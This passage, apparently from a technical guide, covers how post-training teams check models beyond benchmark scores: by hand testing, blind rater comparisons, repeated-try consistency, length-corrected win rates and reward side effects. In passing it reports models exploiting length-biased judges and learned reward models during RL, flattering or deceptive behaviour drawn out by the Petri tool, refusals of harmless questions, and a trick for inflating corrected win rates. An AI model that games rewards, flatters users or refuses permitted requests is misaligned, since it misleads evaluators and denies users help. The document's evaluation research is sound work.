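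When average score is considered first, a checkpoint that people like but that scores clearly lower has little chance of being chosen. Running RL from two candidates partly makes up for this, because it keeps the better-behaved one in contention through a stage that changes scores a great deal. RL raised the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model from 20.4 to 32.5 on the 2025 AIME, so a small deficit before RL is a poor guide to the result afterwards. The team ran this slow and expensive stage a second time because of people's impressions.

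The rule also leaves room for judgment because it sets no threshold for a tie. Judging by the noise in the Olmo 3 tests, a gap of less than about 0.8 points between two nine-test averages could easily be due to chance, so ties should be common and the choice should often depend on the later steps.

During RL, the team tried capping the model's answers at about 8,000 and 16,000 tokens on both model sizes, and the scores hardly differed. But people testing the models in an internal demo noticed undesirable behaviour in the 7-billion-parameter model with the longer cap and in the 32-billion-parameter model with the shorter one, so the team used 8,000 for the small model and 16,000 for the large one. A general preference for long or short answers would not have predicted this pattern. Ettinger and colleagues don't describe the behaviour, so another team can't write a test for it. In their account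 of the selection, they also don't say how many testers there were or whether the testers knew which checkpoint they were using.

### A data bug that left the scores unchanged

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes a better-documented case. The company, which hosts and builds open models, was training SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that can either reason at length or answer directly. After an early round of SFT, the scores looked acceptable. Staff then used the system message, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, to ask the model to play characters such as a pirate. The model ignored whatever they wrote there.

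The cause was a bug in the data processing. The code filled the training format's slot for custom instructions with an empty value, which deleted the system message from every training example. In one example, a user asks for help with an iPhone and the assistant replies as a vampire. With its original system message ("You are a vampire technologist"), the example teaches the model to follow system messages. The bug replaced that message with a default one describing a helpful assistant named SmolLM, so the example taught the model that an ordinary assistant may turn into a vampire. The model did tend to switch character at random mid-conversation. Datasets that relied on such instructions supplied about 64 per cent of the examples in the mix.

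Fixing the bug had no effect on the scores. Hugging Face's test suite for SmolLM3 covered competition mathematics, programming, science, instruction following, tool use, several languages and long documents, but it did not test playing a character. A team that relied on those scores would have had no reason to look for the bug and no sign that the fix had worked. Printing and reading a few formatted examples would have exposed the bug sooner and with less effort, and the conversation with the pirate gave the staff a reason to do this.

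An earlier model in the same family had a similar fault. Its developers had trained it on WebInstruct, a dataset that looked excellent on paper, but in hands-on tests the model answered "How are you?" with equations. They then built a dataset of everyday conversations, which they used again for SmolLM3.

Hugging Face concluded from this experience that developers should always test by hand, and added that more often than not they will find subtle bugs in their data. The rule takes little effort to follow, and the two cases support it. The claim about frequency has weaker support, because developers write up the hands-on tests that found something and seldom count the ones that found nothing or misled them.

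### Side-by-side comparison by paid raters

Impressions from an informal test are hard to weigh against a table of scores. A side-by-side comparison turns them into numbers by having raters read two models' answers to the same prompt and record which is better. In a blind comparison, the organizers also hide the models' names and shuffle the order of the answers so that raters can't favour the model they expect to win.

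Microsoft AI compared the finished MAI-Thinking-1 in this way with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. Experts wrote some of the 1,276 tasks to cover a planned range of uses. The rest came from logs of the company's Copilot assistant, after staff had filtered out personal information, incomplete requests and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. All the tasks were in English, and 30 per cent ran over several turns. The largest groups were open questions, brainstorming and advice, and writing.

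The raters worked for Surge AI, a data-labelling company, and had passed several rounds of screening. They marked each answer as having no issues, minor issues or major issues on each of five qualities, using a search engine to check facts. They then gave an overall preference on a seven-point scale from −1.5 to 1.5. In the table, a positive number favours MAI-Thinking-1.

| | Against Sonnet 4.6 | Against Opus 4.6 |
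|---|---|---|
| Won, tied, lost (per cent) | 49, 6, 45 | 43, 5, 52 |
| Overall preference (±0.06) | +0.07 | −0.07 |
| Conciseness and relevance (±0.02) | +0.11 | +0.07 |
| Style and tone (±0.02) | +0.08 | +0.05 |
| Instruction following (±0.02) | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Factuality (±0.02) | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Completeness (±0.02) | −0.01 | −0.02 |

The separate ratings are more useful to a post-training team than the overall vote. Raters found MAI-Thinking-1 more concise than Opus 4.6 and liked its tone better, but they preferred Opus 4.6 overall, so a pleasant style didn't determine their choice. If a new training method made a model win more comparisons, the separate ratings would show whether its tone had improved while its factual accuracy had declined, which a single preference score can't show.

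The lead over Sonnet 4.6 is narrow. If each task counts as one comparison, the difference between the shares won and lost has a standard deviation of

√((0.49 + 0.45 − 0.04²) / 1276) ≈ 0.027,

or 2.7 points, so a four-point lead could be luck. The overall preference, which also counts how strongly raters felt, only just clears its margin of error. Two checkpoints from the same recipe will usually differ by less than two companies' models do. With the same share of ties, a two-point lead would need about 9,000 comparisons to stand out from chance, and each comparison involves careful reading and fact-checking. A company can afford that for a few finalists but not for every change to a recipe.

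Microsoft AI reports strong agreement among its raters, but it doesn't mention hiding the models' names from them. Hiding the names matters less for outside raters than for a researcher comparing their own new checkpoint with the old one.

### Consistency across repeated tries

A tester or rater usually sees one answer to each prompt, and the next answer to the same prompt may be wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters on easy questions. They began with popular social-media posts in which people showed new models making elementary mistakes, in effect the public's hands-on tests. They wrote new questions of the same kinds, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. For each question, they wrote variants that changed the names, clause order or layout but required the same skill.

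The final test has 136 families of four prompts, and 18 models answered each prompt six times. The strict score is the chance that a model gets a whole family right when it answers each of the four prompts four times, which makes 16 answers. If *c* of the six recorded answers to a prompt are correct, the chance that four drawn at random are all correct is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from *n*. The family's score is the product of these chances over its four prompts. Suppose a model makes a single mistake in its 24 answers to a family. Its ordinary single-try score is 23/24, or 96 per cent. Its strict score is 1 × 1 × 1 × 5/15, or 33 per cent.

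The table's last column shows the strict score each model would get if its mistakes occurred at random, which is its single-try score raised to the sixteenth power.

| Model | Single try | Strict score | Strict score if mistakes were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 70 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 59 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 | 23 |
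| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 18.6 | 0.2 |

Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 on the strict score. About four points of the larger gap come from refusals to answer harmless questions. Every model does far better on the strict score than it would if its mistakes were random, because they cluster on particular prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra fails the same few prompts nearly every time. Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall, averaged over the 18 models, to prompts that a model always fails and half to prompts that it sometimes fails.

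On this evidence, the strict score would rarely change a team's choice between checkpoints. Ranking the 18 models by single-try score gives the same order as the strict score, except for two pairs of neighbours. The strict score matters more for deciding what a model is fit to do, because an automated process that runs thousands of times without supervision can't ask again after a wrong answer, as a person chatting could.

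The figures also exaggerate how unreliable models are in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one model in a test panel had failed. Misreading images accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. On text alone, the nine best models had strict scores between 83 and 97 per cent.

In one family of four prompts about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt. Models answered that prompt wrongly 78 times out of 108, and the other three prompts combined 11 times out of 324. Among the 12 best models, most families with any mistakes had them on just one of the four prompts. A tester who asks a question once and gets a good answer has therefore learned little about close variants of it, and asking again in different words takes almost no effort.

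### Automating the search

People read slowly, so researchers have tried to use models for some of the reading. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares two models' answers to the same prompts. GPT-4o reads a small sample, five prompts at a time, and proposes ways the models differ, such as one being more formal and the other friendlier. Two other models then judge a separate set of answers, deciding, for example, which answer in each pair is friendlier. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie.

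The system drops a proposed difference if the judges' agreement is below 0.2 on Cohen's kappa, a lenient cut-off on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. It also drops differences that barely separate the models. It then looks for further differences in the answers it still can't attribute to the right model.

VibeCheck found that, in real conversations, Llama 3 70B was friendlier and funnier than GPT-4 and more willing to say controversial things. A simple classifier using traits like these could tell which model had written an answer 80 per cent of the time, but it predicted which answer users preferred only 61 per cent of the time, where guessing would give about 50. The method is therefore much better at describing how two models differ than at predicting which one people will like. If a classifier can recognize a model from a handful of traits,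 a researcher who has used a checkpoint for weeks can probably recognize it in a blind test.

To check what the system overlooks, Dunlap and colleagues gave it answers written by GPT-3.5 and by people. Two hundred annotators had already compared these answers, and ten differences had been listed. The system found most of the ten, but it missed that GPT-3.5 sometimes made up facts and that GPT-3.5 answered the literal question where people responded to what the questioner meant. The researchers attribute these misses to the model that proposes the differences, which probably has the same weaknesses. For a team about to release an assistant, failing to detect made-up facts is the more serious of these misses.

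VibeCheck can also miss rare faults, because it is designed to discard any trait on which one model outscores the other by less than 0.05 on average. If a new checkpoint flatters the user in 3 per cent of its answers and the old one never does, the average difference is 0.03, so VibeCheck would discard the trait. A lower cut-off would keep it, along with many differences that are only noise.

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, uses multi-turn conversations instead. One model follows a short written instruction to draw out some behaviour, such as flattery or deception, from the model under test, and another model grades the transcript. This can reveal behaviour that appears only after a long exchange, which VibeCheck can't do because it uses single answers. But the search covers only what the instructions suggest, and the grader has the usual faults of an LLM judge.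 Before a team treats a difference between two checkpoints as real, people need to read a sample of the transcripts, including some that the grader passed.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) that roughly correspond to character traits. Software can find the direction for a trait from a written description alone. Before training, a team can screen data by measuring how far each example's activations lie from the model's own along that direction. Examples that lie far off are likely to shift the model's character, even when an ordinary content filter wouldn't flag their text. The team can also use the direction to monitor the trait during use, or to weaken it while the model is running.

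How far a team can trust such a screen depends on how often it flags harmless examples. In an invented case with 2.3 million examples, about the size of the SFT mix for Olmo 3 Think, 1 per cent would harm the model's character. A screen that catches 90 per cent of those but also flags 5 per cent of the rest would flag about 135,000 examples, of which 85 per cent are harmless. Deleting them all might do little damage, but it could remove a skill whose examples happen to be written in an unusual style. Reading them first would take far longer than most teams have.

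### Weaknesses of hands-on tests

The most obvious weakness is the small number of prompts. If a fault appears in a share *p* of answers, the chance of encountering it at least once in *n* prompts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 50 prompts, testers have only about a 40 per cent chance of encountering a fault that affects one answer in a hundred. They need about 300 prompts to raise that chance to 95 per cent, and they must also recognize the fault.

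But the SmolLM3 faults weren't rare in this sense. The model ignored the system message every time, so a single system message asking it to play a pirate was enough to show the fault. Trying fifty different kinds of use is a better way to find faults like that than asking five hundred questions of one kind. People can also follow up an odd answer with another question, which a fixed test can't do.

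Shared taste is harder to deal with. Researchers who work together tend to like the same things, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than agreement among ten strangers. Nearly all of Olmo 3's testers favoured brevity, but a group of students might have wanted more explanation. Outside raters help, though they have biases too. Hugging Face treats crowdsourced votes as weak evidence because crowds favour flattery and flowery writing over usefulness.

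People also miss errors. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each candidate question without looking anything up. When one question asked about an event that never happened, three of the four answered with a real treaty. Raters who make that mistake won't mark a model down for it. Microsoft AI sensibly requires raters to check facts with a search engine, though this takes considerable time.

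A team also has to decide what to tell its testers. Testers with no instructions may notice something nobody thought of, but they may also spend their time on ordinary conversations that reveal little. In its safety testing, Microsoft AI gave testers a list of scenarios, each with a goal and a policy to get the model to break within five to ten turns. Over 15 rounds, they worked through more than 2,170 scenarios. Six patterns of attack kept recurring, such as presenting a harmful request as fiction, and these became a checklist for collecting further prompts. The same approach would suit milder faults like flattery or rambling. But testers working through a list have less time to notice unexpected problems, so a team needs some free exploration as well.

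Vague verdicts are also easy to overrule, as OpenAI's testers found in April 2025. A tester's impression carries more weight when a blind comparison supports it, even one with only 20 prompts. A tester with no real preference between two checkpoints has about a 2 per cent chance of choosing the new one 15 times or more. Such a result is therefore unlikely to be luck, though it still reflects one person's taste.

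A team can also turn an observation into a test. On an earlier project, Hugging Face staff had noticed that a model trained only on single questions and answers couldn't carry its reasoning over to longer conversations. For SmolLM3, they borrowed an idea from Qwen3's developers and wrote an automatic check that switches extended reasoning on or off at each turn and records whether the model complies. The early model failed badly after the first turn. The staff then built a dataset of longer conversations, and the score rose sharply. Because the check was now part of the development suite, a recipe could overfit to it like any other test, so hands-on testers have to keep finding new questions.

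## Gains in score tied to longer answers and chat style

Testers notice wordiness quickly, but it raises many scores. Judges, graders and preference data tend to favour longer answers, and this length bias can make a training method look better than it is. Headings, bold type and bulleted lists have a similar effect because they make an answer look organized, whether or not it contains more. When a chat score rises, a team needs to find out how much of the rise comes from length and layout, and whether users would want the change anyway.

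### Where length bias comes from

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* prints two answers to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" Both come from the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, one from before preference tuning and one from after. The earlier answer is four paragraphs of plain prose. The later one is about twice as long, with a numbered list, bold labels and extra sections on applications and challenges. Lambert, who wrote the textbook, thinks the two answers contain similar information.

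The growth occurred even though Tülu 3 used a version of DPO adjusted for length. This version divides each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens, so that a long answer doesn't carry more weight merely because it has more tokens. But the model can still learn to write more if the preferred answers in the data are usually longer.

Some of the preference for longer answers comes from people. On Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models, the average user often prefers long, complete answers to terse ones. Lambert suggests that long answers feel more thorough and trustworthy to people who judge them quickly. Models trained to match the average rater then give wordier answers, even to users who prefer shorter ones.

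LLM judges can have a stronger bias than people. In *Style over Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o-mini compare several models' answers with those of an older GPT-4, both overall and on completeness, correctness, safety, conciseness and style. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had the highest overall score, 67.8, where 50 means equal to GPT-4. It scored 73.9 on completeness and 72.8 on style, but only 54.4 on correctness and 17.0 on conciseness.

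The researchers then damaged that model's answers in one way at a time and measured how much of its score it lost.

| Change made to every answer | Share of the score lost (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, with a plain vocabulary | 8 |
| One important fact made wrong | 13 |
| Compressed as far as possible, with the facts kept | 63 |
| Rewritten in a sarcastic tone | 96 |

The compression result overstates the bias against ordinary brevity, because text compressed as far as possible is unpleasant to read. The penalty for errors may be small because the judge had no reference answers and failed to detect the wrong facts. A stronger judge would probably catch more of them. Even so, a team that trained its model against this judge could raise its score far more by adding words than by removing mistakes.

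Preference data can also favor longer answers when no judge is involved. Many of Olmo 3's preference pairs pair a large model's answer with a small model's, and the large model writes more. In a fifth of these pairs, the preferred answer was more than 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. For pairs chosen by an LLM judge, the figure was 538 tokens.

DPO does not separate the difference the team cares about from other differences between the preferred and rejected answers. If the preferred answer is the longer one in 90 per cent of pairs, a model that learns only to favour length will rank 90 per cent of the pairs correctly.

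### Correcting a win rate for length

AlpacaEval 2, a widely used chat test with 805 instructions, has a built-in correction for length. For each instruction, an LLM judge compares the tested model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities.

The test's developers at first left length uncorrected, because people showed a similar preference in the data they had analysed. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, models began to exploit the bias in ways that would probably not have worked on people. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore estimated what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted this equation to the judge's verdicts:

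P(win) = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(Δ/*s*) + ψγ),

where logistic(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The term θ is the model's general strength compared with the baseline. Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how much length affects the verdict. The tanh function flattens out, so the hundredth extra sentence counts for less than the first. Finally, γ is the difficulty of the instruction, and ψ is how strongly difficulty affects this particular model.

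The calculation has four steps.

1. Collect the judge's verdicts on all 805 instructions.
2. Estimate the difficulty γ of each instruction from all the models on the leaderboard together.
3. Keep those difficulties fixed and fit θ, φ and ψ for each model separately. This way, adding a new model leaves the existing scores unchanged.
4. Remove the length term and average what remains over the instructions:

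corrected win rate = 100 × average of logistic(θ + ψγ).

A hypothetical model has θ = −0.4 and φ = 0.8. On an instruction for which γ is zero, its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the length term adds 0.61, and the predicted chance of winning is logistic(0.21), or 55 per cent. Without the length term, the chance is logistic(−0.4), or 40 per cent, so the model appears to beat the baseline only because its answer is longer.

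On the real leaderboard, the correction raised the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, from 15.8 to 30.2, a gain of 20 places. A version of Mistral tuned with DPO, whose answers were 28 per cent longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9 to 30.0 and lost eight places. Across 38 models, the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. That suggests the judge had overvalued length compared with human voters, although the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

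Dubois and colleagues also tested whether a model could still raise its score by writing more. They told each model to be either as concise or as detailed as possible.

| Model | Raw win rate: concise, then detailed | Corrected win rate: concise, then detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9, then 64.3 | 41.9, then 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7, then 24.6 | 23.0, then 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4, then 23.2 | 21.6, then 33.8 |
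| Claude 2.1 | 9.2, then 24.4 | 18.2, then 30.3 |

The correction works almost perfectly for Mixtral, but for Claude 2.1, asking for detail instead of concision still adds 12 points, down from 15 without the correction. This is probably because the equation estimates φ, the length term, by comparing a model's relatively long answers with its relatively short ones. If a request for detail makes all of a model's answers more appealing to the judge, much of that gain goes into θ, the strength term, which the correction leaves in place.

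*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found the same weakness in an 8-billion-parameter model trained to follow length requests. The model's corrected win rate ranged from 23 to 29 per cent when only the requested length changed. A team that sees a five-point gain on AlpacaEval 2 should therefore still compare average answer length before and after.

The correction also does not remove other biases. Judges tend to favour lists and their own writing. Mistral Large had a win rate of 32.7 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and baseline, and 45.5 with itself as the judge. The five models in that comparison kept the same order under three different judges, so this bias affects the size of a gain more than the ranking. Dubois and colleagues note that a team could add a term to the equation for any of these features, but no such term would make the judge better at spotting false statements.

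Correcting for length also creates a new way to cheat. A developer can cut every answer to a few characters, except the good ones that are already about as long as the baseline's. The short answers then lose, so the equation attributes the losses to length and predicts that the model would do well at full length. When the researchers did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7 but the corrected one was 25.9. Adding a penalty on large values of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2, which is still more than three times the raw rate, although anyone who read the answers would spot the trick immediately.

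A related method corrects the reward model used in training, so that the assistant is less likely to learn the bias. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* treats the average reward of answers of similar length as the contribution of length, and subtracts it. Suppose answers of about 400 words receive 0.70 on average and answers of about 100 words receive 0.40. A long answer with a reward of 0.75 then gets 0.05, and a short one with 0.60 gets 0.20, so the short one now ranks higher. The method improved results by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better answer. However, if long answers to some kinds of question really are better, the subtraction removes part of their advantage.

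### Olmo 3 Instruct: shorter answers and a later gain

The Olmo team dealt with length in the preference data itself, through the 100-token limit described earlier. They applied the limit only to ordinary and multi-turn conversations and exempted the mathematics pairs, because extra length helps a model reason through a problem.

The limit made answers much shorter but lowered scores on AIME and MATH. The filter had not changed the mathematics data, so the model had probably learned to write shorter answers in conversation and then done the same in mathematics, where it needed more space. The team would have dropped the limit based on scores alone, but kept it because its hands-on testers preferred the shorter answers.

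After the team ran RL, the model with the length limit performed better than the one without it, even though it had started from lower scores. It also improved more steadily on most tests, while runs from the wordier checkpoint showed earlier signs of instability or decline. The released 7-billion-parameter model scored 87.3 on MATH, up from 79.6 before RL, and 44.3 on the 2024 AIME, up from 23.5. The team gives no scores for its comparison with the wordier run, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

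The team conjectures that the short model used its limited tokens more efficiently. During RL, the 7-billion-parameter model could write at most about 8,000 tokens per response. A wordy model is more likely to reach that limit before giving a final answer, and a mathematics response without a final answer earns no reward.

Wordy answers could slow learning if they run out of space during training. Suppose the model writes eight answers to each problem, and the training program discards any group in which all eight get the same reward, because it has nothing to compare. With enough space, the model solves a hard problem 20 per cent of the time, so the chance of at least one success in eight tries is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83 per cent. If it runs out of space in 60 per cent of its tries, its success rate drops to 8 per cent and the chance of at least one success drops to 1 − 0.92⁸, or 49 per cent. The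 model would then learn nothing from about half of the hard problems, although it can sometimes solve them when it has enough space.

The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. When the team doubled the limit to about 16,000 tokens, scores hardly changed, which suggests that the original limit wasn't a serious constraint for the models in that experiment. But a model that already writes concisely would gain little from a higher limit. Running RL from the wordy checkpoint with both limits would be more informative. If the explanation is right, the wordy model should catch up at the higher limit.

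The reversal shows that the loss on AIME and MATH was a poor reason to reject the length limit. The team accepted that loss before knowing that RL would make up for it, and was willing to accept it permanently. The reversal comes from one recipe, and the team explains it only for the 7-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't mean that shorter answers always help in the end.

### Olmo 3 Think: a lower chat score

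For Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning model, the team made the opposite trade-off. The table shows results for the 32-billion-parameter version at different stages of training. Version 3.1 is the same model after 2,300 steps of RL instead of 750. IFBench tests how well a model follows precise instructions, and the team had not used it during development. ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles.

| Test | After SFT | After preference tuning | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
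|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (corrected) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| ZebraLogic | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

The chat score rose 9.5 points with preference tuning, then lost all of that gain during RL. The last drop, 5.1 points, is by itself almost three times the noise expected between two single runs of AlpacaEval. Because the win rate is corrected for length, a change in answer length probably doesn't explain much of the loss.

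The RL mix was meant to preserve chat quality. About a fifth of its prompts were general chat requests, with an LLM judge scoring the responses. In an experiment at 7 billion parameters, RL on precise instructions alone had raised the instruction-following score but lowered the AlpacaEval score, and adding the other kinds of prompt had prevented the drop. In the released 7-billion-parameter Think model, RL raised the chat score slightly, from 50.6 to 52.1, but the same mix didn't prevent a drop in the larger model.

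Lambert cites Olmo 3, whose developers did extensive chat training but then preferred a checkpoint with higher mathematics, coding and reasoning scores to the ones that LLM judges rated highest. The choice makes sense for a model used mainly for hard problems. A 33.7-point gain on an unfamiliar test of instruction following is also worth more to most users than a 9.5-point gain from a judge with known biases. For a model meant for everyday conversation, the same trade would need stronger support from hands-on tests.

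A laboratory also has reasons to make the opposite choice. In a humorous note, the Olmo team admits that it doesn't love the style of models with high AlpacaEval scores. But a small laboratory needs the attention that a high score attracts. Lambert describes a wave of research papers in 2023 and 2024 that responded to the same incentive. One of them, an April 2024 paper on Direct Nash Optimization, presented a 7-billion-parameter model that beat versions of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. Models like this rarely became popular because they were not robust in general use.

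In the public description of a Qwen1.5 chat model, Alibaba's Qwen team wrote that DPO "leads to improvements in human preference evaluation but degradation in benchmark evaluation", and promised a fix in the very near future. Lambert attributes the remark to the original Qwen models of 2023, but the Qwen1.5 series dates from February 2024. The team later deleted both statements, leaving only a mention that it had used SFT and DPO. The description gave no figures for the trade-off, so it doesn't show how large the effect was.

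### Choosing a version for a public leaderboard

Companies can also raise a chat score on public leaderboards without improving the released model. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study led by Cohere Labs and cited in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025), describes how companies could exploit a lack of transparency at LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, to raise their scores. LMArena responded with clarifications.

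Selection alone can inflate a rating. If a company privately tests 20 equally good versions and publishes only the best result, luck raises that result, just as it would for the best of 20 useless training methods. If the versions differ in quality, choosing the one people like best is ordinary product development, as long as the company releases that version. If it releases a different one, developers can learn little from the rating about the model they are getting.

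### Whether style is part of quality

All of this treats gains from style as suspect, but Lambert's textbook argues that style is a real source of value, since an author can write a new bestseller by retelling familiar material. A model that is more enjoyable to use is a better product even if it has no new knowledge. For example, Lambert and others attribute Llama 3's high Arena rating to answers that were more succinct and clever than those of other models at the time. This supports the value of style but not of length, because voters were rewarding shorter answers.

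Longer answers can also be better. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2025) divides an answer's appeal into its trustworthiness, such as whether it is correct and consistent, and the amount of information it contains. Trustworthiness doesn't depend on length, but the amount of information grows with it. If judges prefer long answers because they contain more information, a correction that removes the effect of length also removes credit for some real quality. The researchers propose comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length, so that a long answer has to contain more information than another long answer to win.

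Published scores from Qwen show that answer length is far from the only thing that affects AlpacaEval win rates. The 7-, 14- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen1.5 had raw win rates of 13.2, 19.7 and 27.2 per cent, though their answers had almost the same average length. The increase therefore came from something else that improves with model size. The test can detect real improvement, but a team has to keep length steady to see it.

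But longer answers don't always contain more information. The longer Tülu 3 answer said much the same as the shorter one, and the judge in Feuer and colleagues' experiments heavily penalized compressed answers that were supposed to keep all their facts. To check whether a gain comes from length, a team can have an editor shorten the new model's answers to the old model's length without removing any facts, then have raters compare the two models' answers blind. If raters still prefer the new model, the gain comes from its content or its way of explaining things; otherwise it came from length, and the team can ask whether its users want the extra words.

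Whether a preference for long answers reflects their quality may depend on how carefully people read. If Lambert is right that long answers seem more thorough to people who judge quickly, raters should vote once on first reading and again after using the answer, for example to fix a program or plan a journey. If raters still prefer the long answer after using it, that is good evidence of quality, while a change of mind suggests that the model has learned to make a good first impression, as flattering models do.

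Even careful raters won't agree on a single best length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that many requests have no well-defined right length, and that a fairer test states the desired length in the request. A team could then measure whether a model can write briefly or at length when asked, separately from how much it writes by default. The team still has to choose that default, because most people don't specify a length. Someone who asks why the sky is blue may want one sentence or a page, and the question doesn't indicate which.

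## Rewards that raise scores and damage other behaviour

Extra length is easy to measure, but other side effects of a reward, such as unreadable reasoning, weaker programming or cheating on tests, take longer to find. A team that finds one can drop the reward, reduce its weight, use it for less of the training or repair the grader that assigns it. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and Anthropic have described such decisions, though with very different amounts of evidence.

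### DeepSeek-R1: paying for readable reasoning

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a model called R1-Zero using only RL, without example answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward with two equal parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning in the required format. Neither part depended on whether a person could follow the reasoning. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

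To train the released model, R1, Guo and colleagues began with SFT on thousands of examples of more conversational reasoning. They then ran RL with an extra reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. In an ablation on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward stopped the reasoning from becoming less consistent in its language as training went on. With the reward, the mathematics score hardly changed and the coding score fell slightly, but the researchers kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read. They show the loss only as curves for the smaller model, so its size in the 671-billion-parameter R1 is unknown. The reward also depends directly on the visible reasoning, which some laboratories exclude from all rewards so that it stays informative.

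The conversational examples affected scores much more than the language reward did. The table shows R1 at each of its four stages, with R1-Zero for comparison. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, and Codeforces is a programming contest site that rates its competitors.

| Test | R1-Zero | After first SFT | After first RL | After second SFT | R1, after second RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
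| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (corrected) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |

R1's AIME score recovered, but its CNMO and GPQA scores stayed below R1-Zero's. A team that cared only about those two tests would have preferred R1-Zero, even though its output was unreadable and it followed fewer than half of IFEval's instructions. The two training recipes differ in too many ways to show exactly how much making the output readable lowered the scores. For instance, R1-Zero had 10,400 steps of uninterrupted RL.

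### A preference reward for the last 400 steps

Guo and colleagues chose not to use learned reward models for mathematics, coding and logic because they had seen models learn to exploit such rewards during long RL runs. Retraining the reward model to keep up would also have taken a lot of compute and complicated the training process. A program could check the answers to these problems, so they lost little by leaving learned reward models out.

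No program can check whether an essay is helpful, so DeepSeek's researchers trained a reward model for general requests. An earlier DeepSeek model compared each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled, and the researchers kept only the pairs with a clear winner. They also balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers across the whole set of 66,000 pairs, so that the reward model would not learn to favour answers for their length. Despite these precautions, the reward kept rising during training while the performance of the model being trained fell on Codeforces.

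The researchers therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second RL stage. Over the whole stage, scores rose on two chat tests judged by an LLM, by 25.5 points on AlpacaEval and from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard. The Codeforces rating also rose, so any damage the preference rewards did to programming was smaller than the gains from the rest of the stage.

The chat gains probably overstate the improvement. The model that labelled the training pairs used Arena-Hard's prompt format, so the training reward and the test scored answers by similar criteria. Human votes offer some independent evidence of improvement. A week after its release, R1 shared first place on Chatbot Arena in the ranking that adjusts for length and formatting.

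DeepSeek documented these decisions well by the standards of the field. *Nature* published the work in September 2025, and one of its peer reviewers, Subbarao Kambhampati, says in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers* that the company "basically showed its hand". But the evidence for the 400-step limit is a single pair of curves. It justifies having a limit, but without a comparison with, say, 200 and 800 steps, it doesn't show that 400 was the right one. The decision not to use reward models for reasoning has weaker support, because the curves come from the helpfulness reward, not a reward model that graded mathematics.

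### Qwen3: a loss the team accepted

The Qwen team faced a similar trade-off between hard reasoning and general usefulness, and it accepted lower scores on the hard problems. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages of post-training for the team's largest models. The first two taught the model to reason at length. The third used SFT to add a "non-thinking" mode, in which the model answers directly. The last was RL on more than 20 kinds of general task, such as following a format or calling a tool, with rewards from fixed rules, an LLM judge and a reward model.

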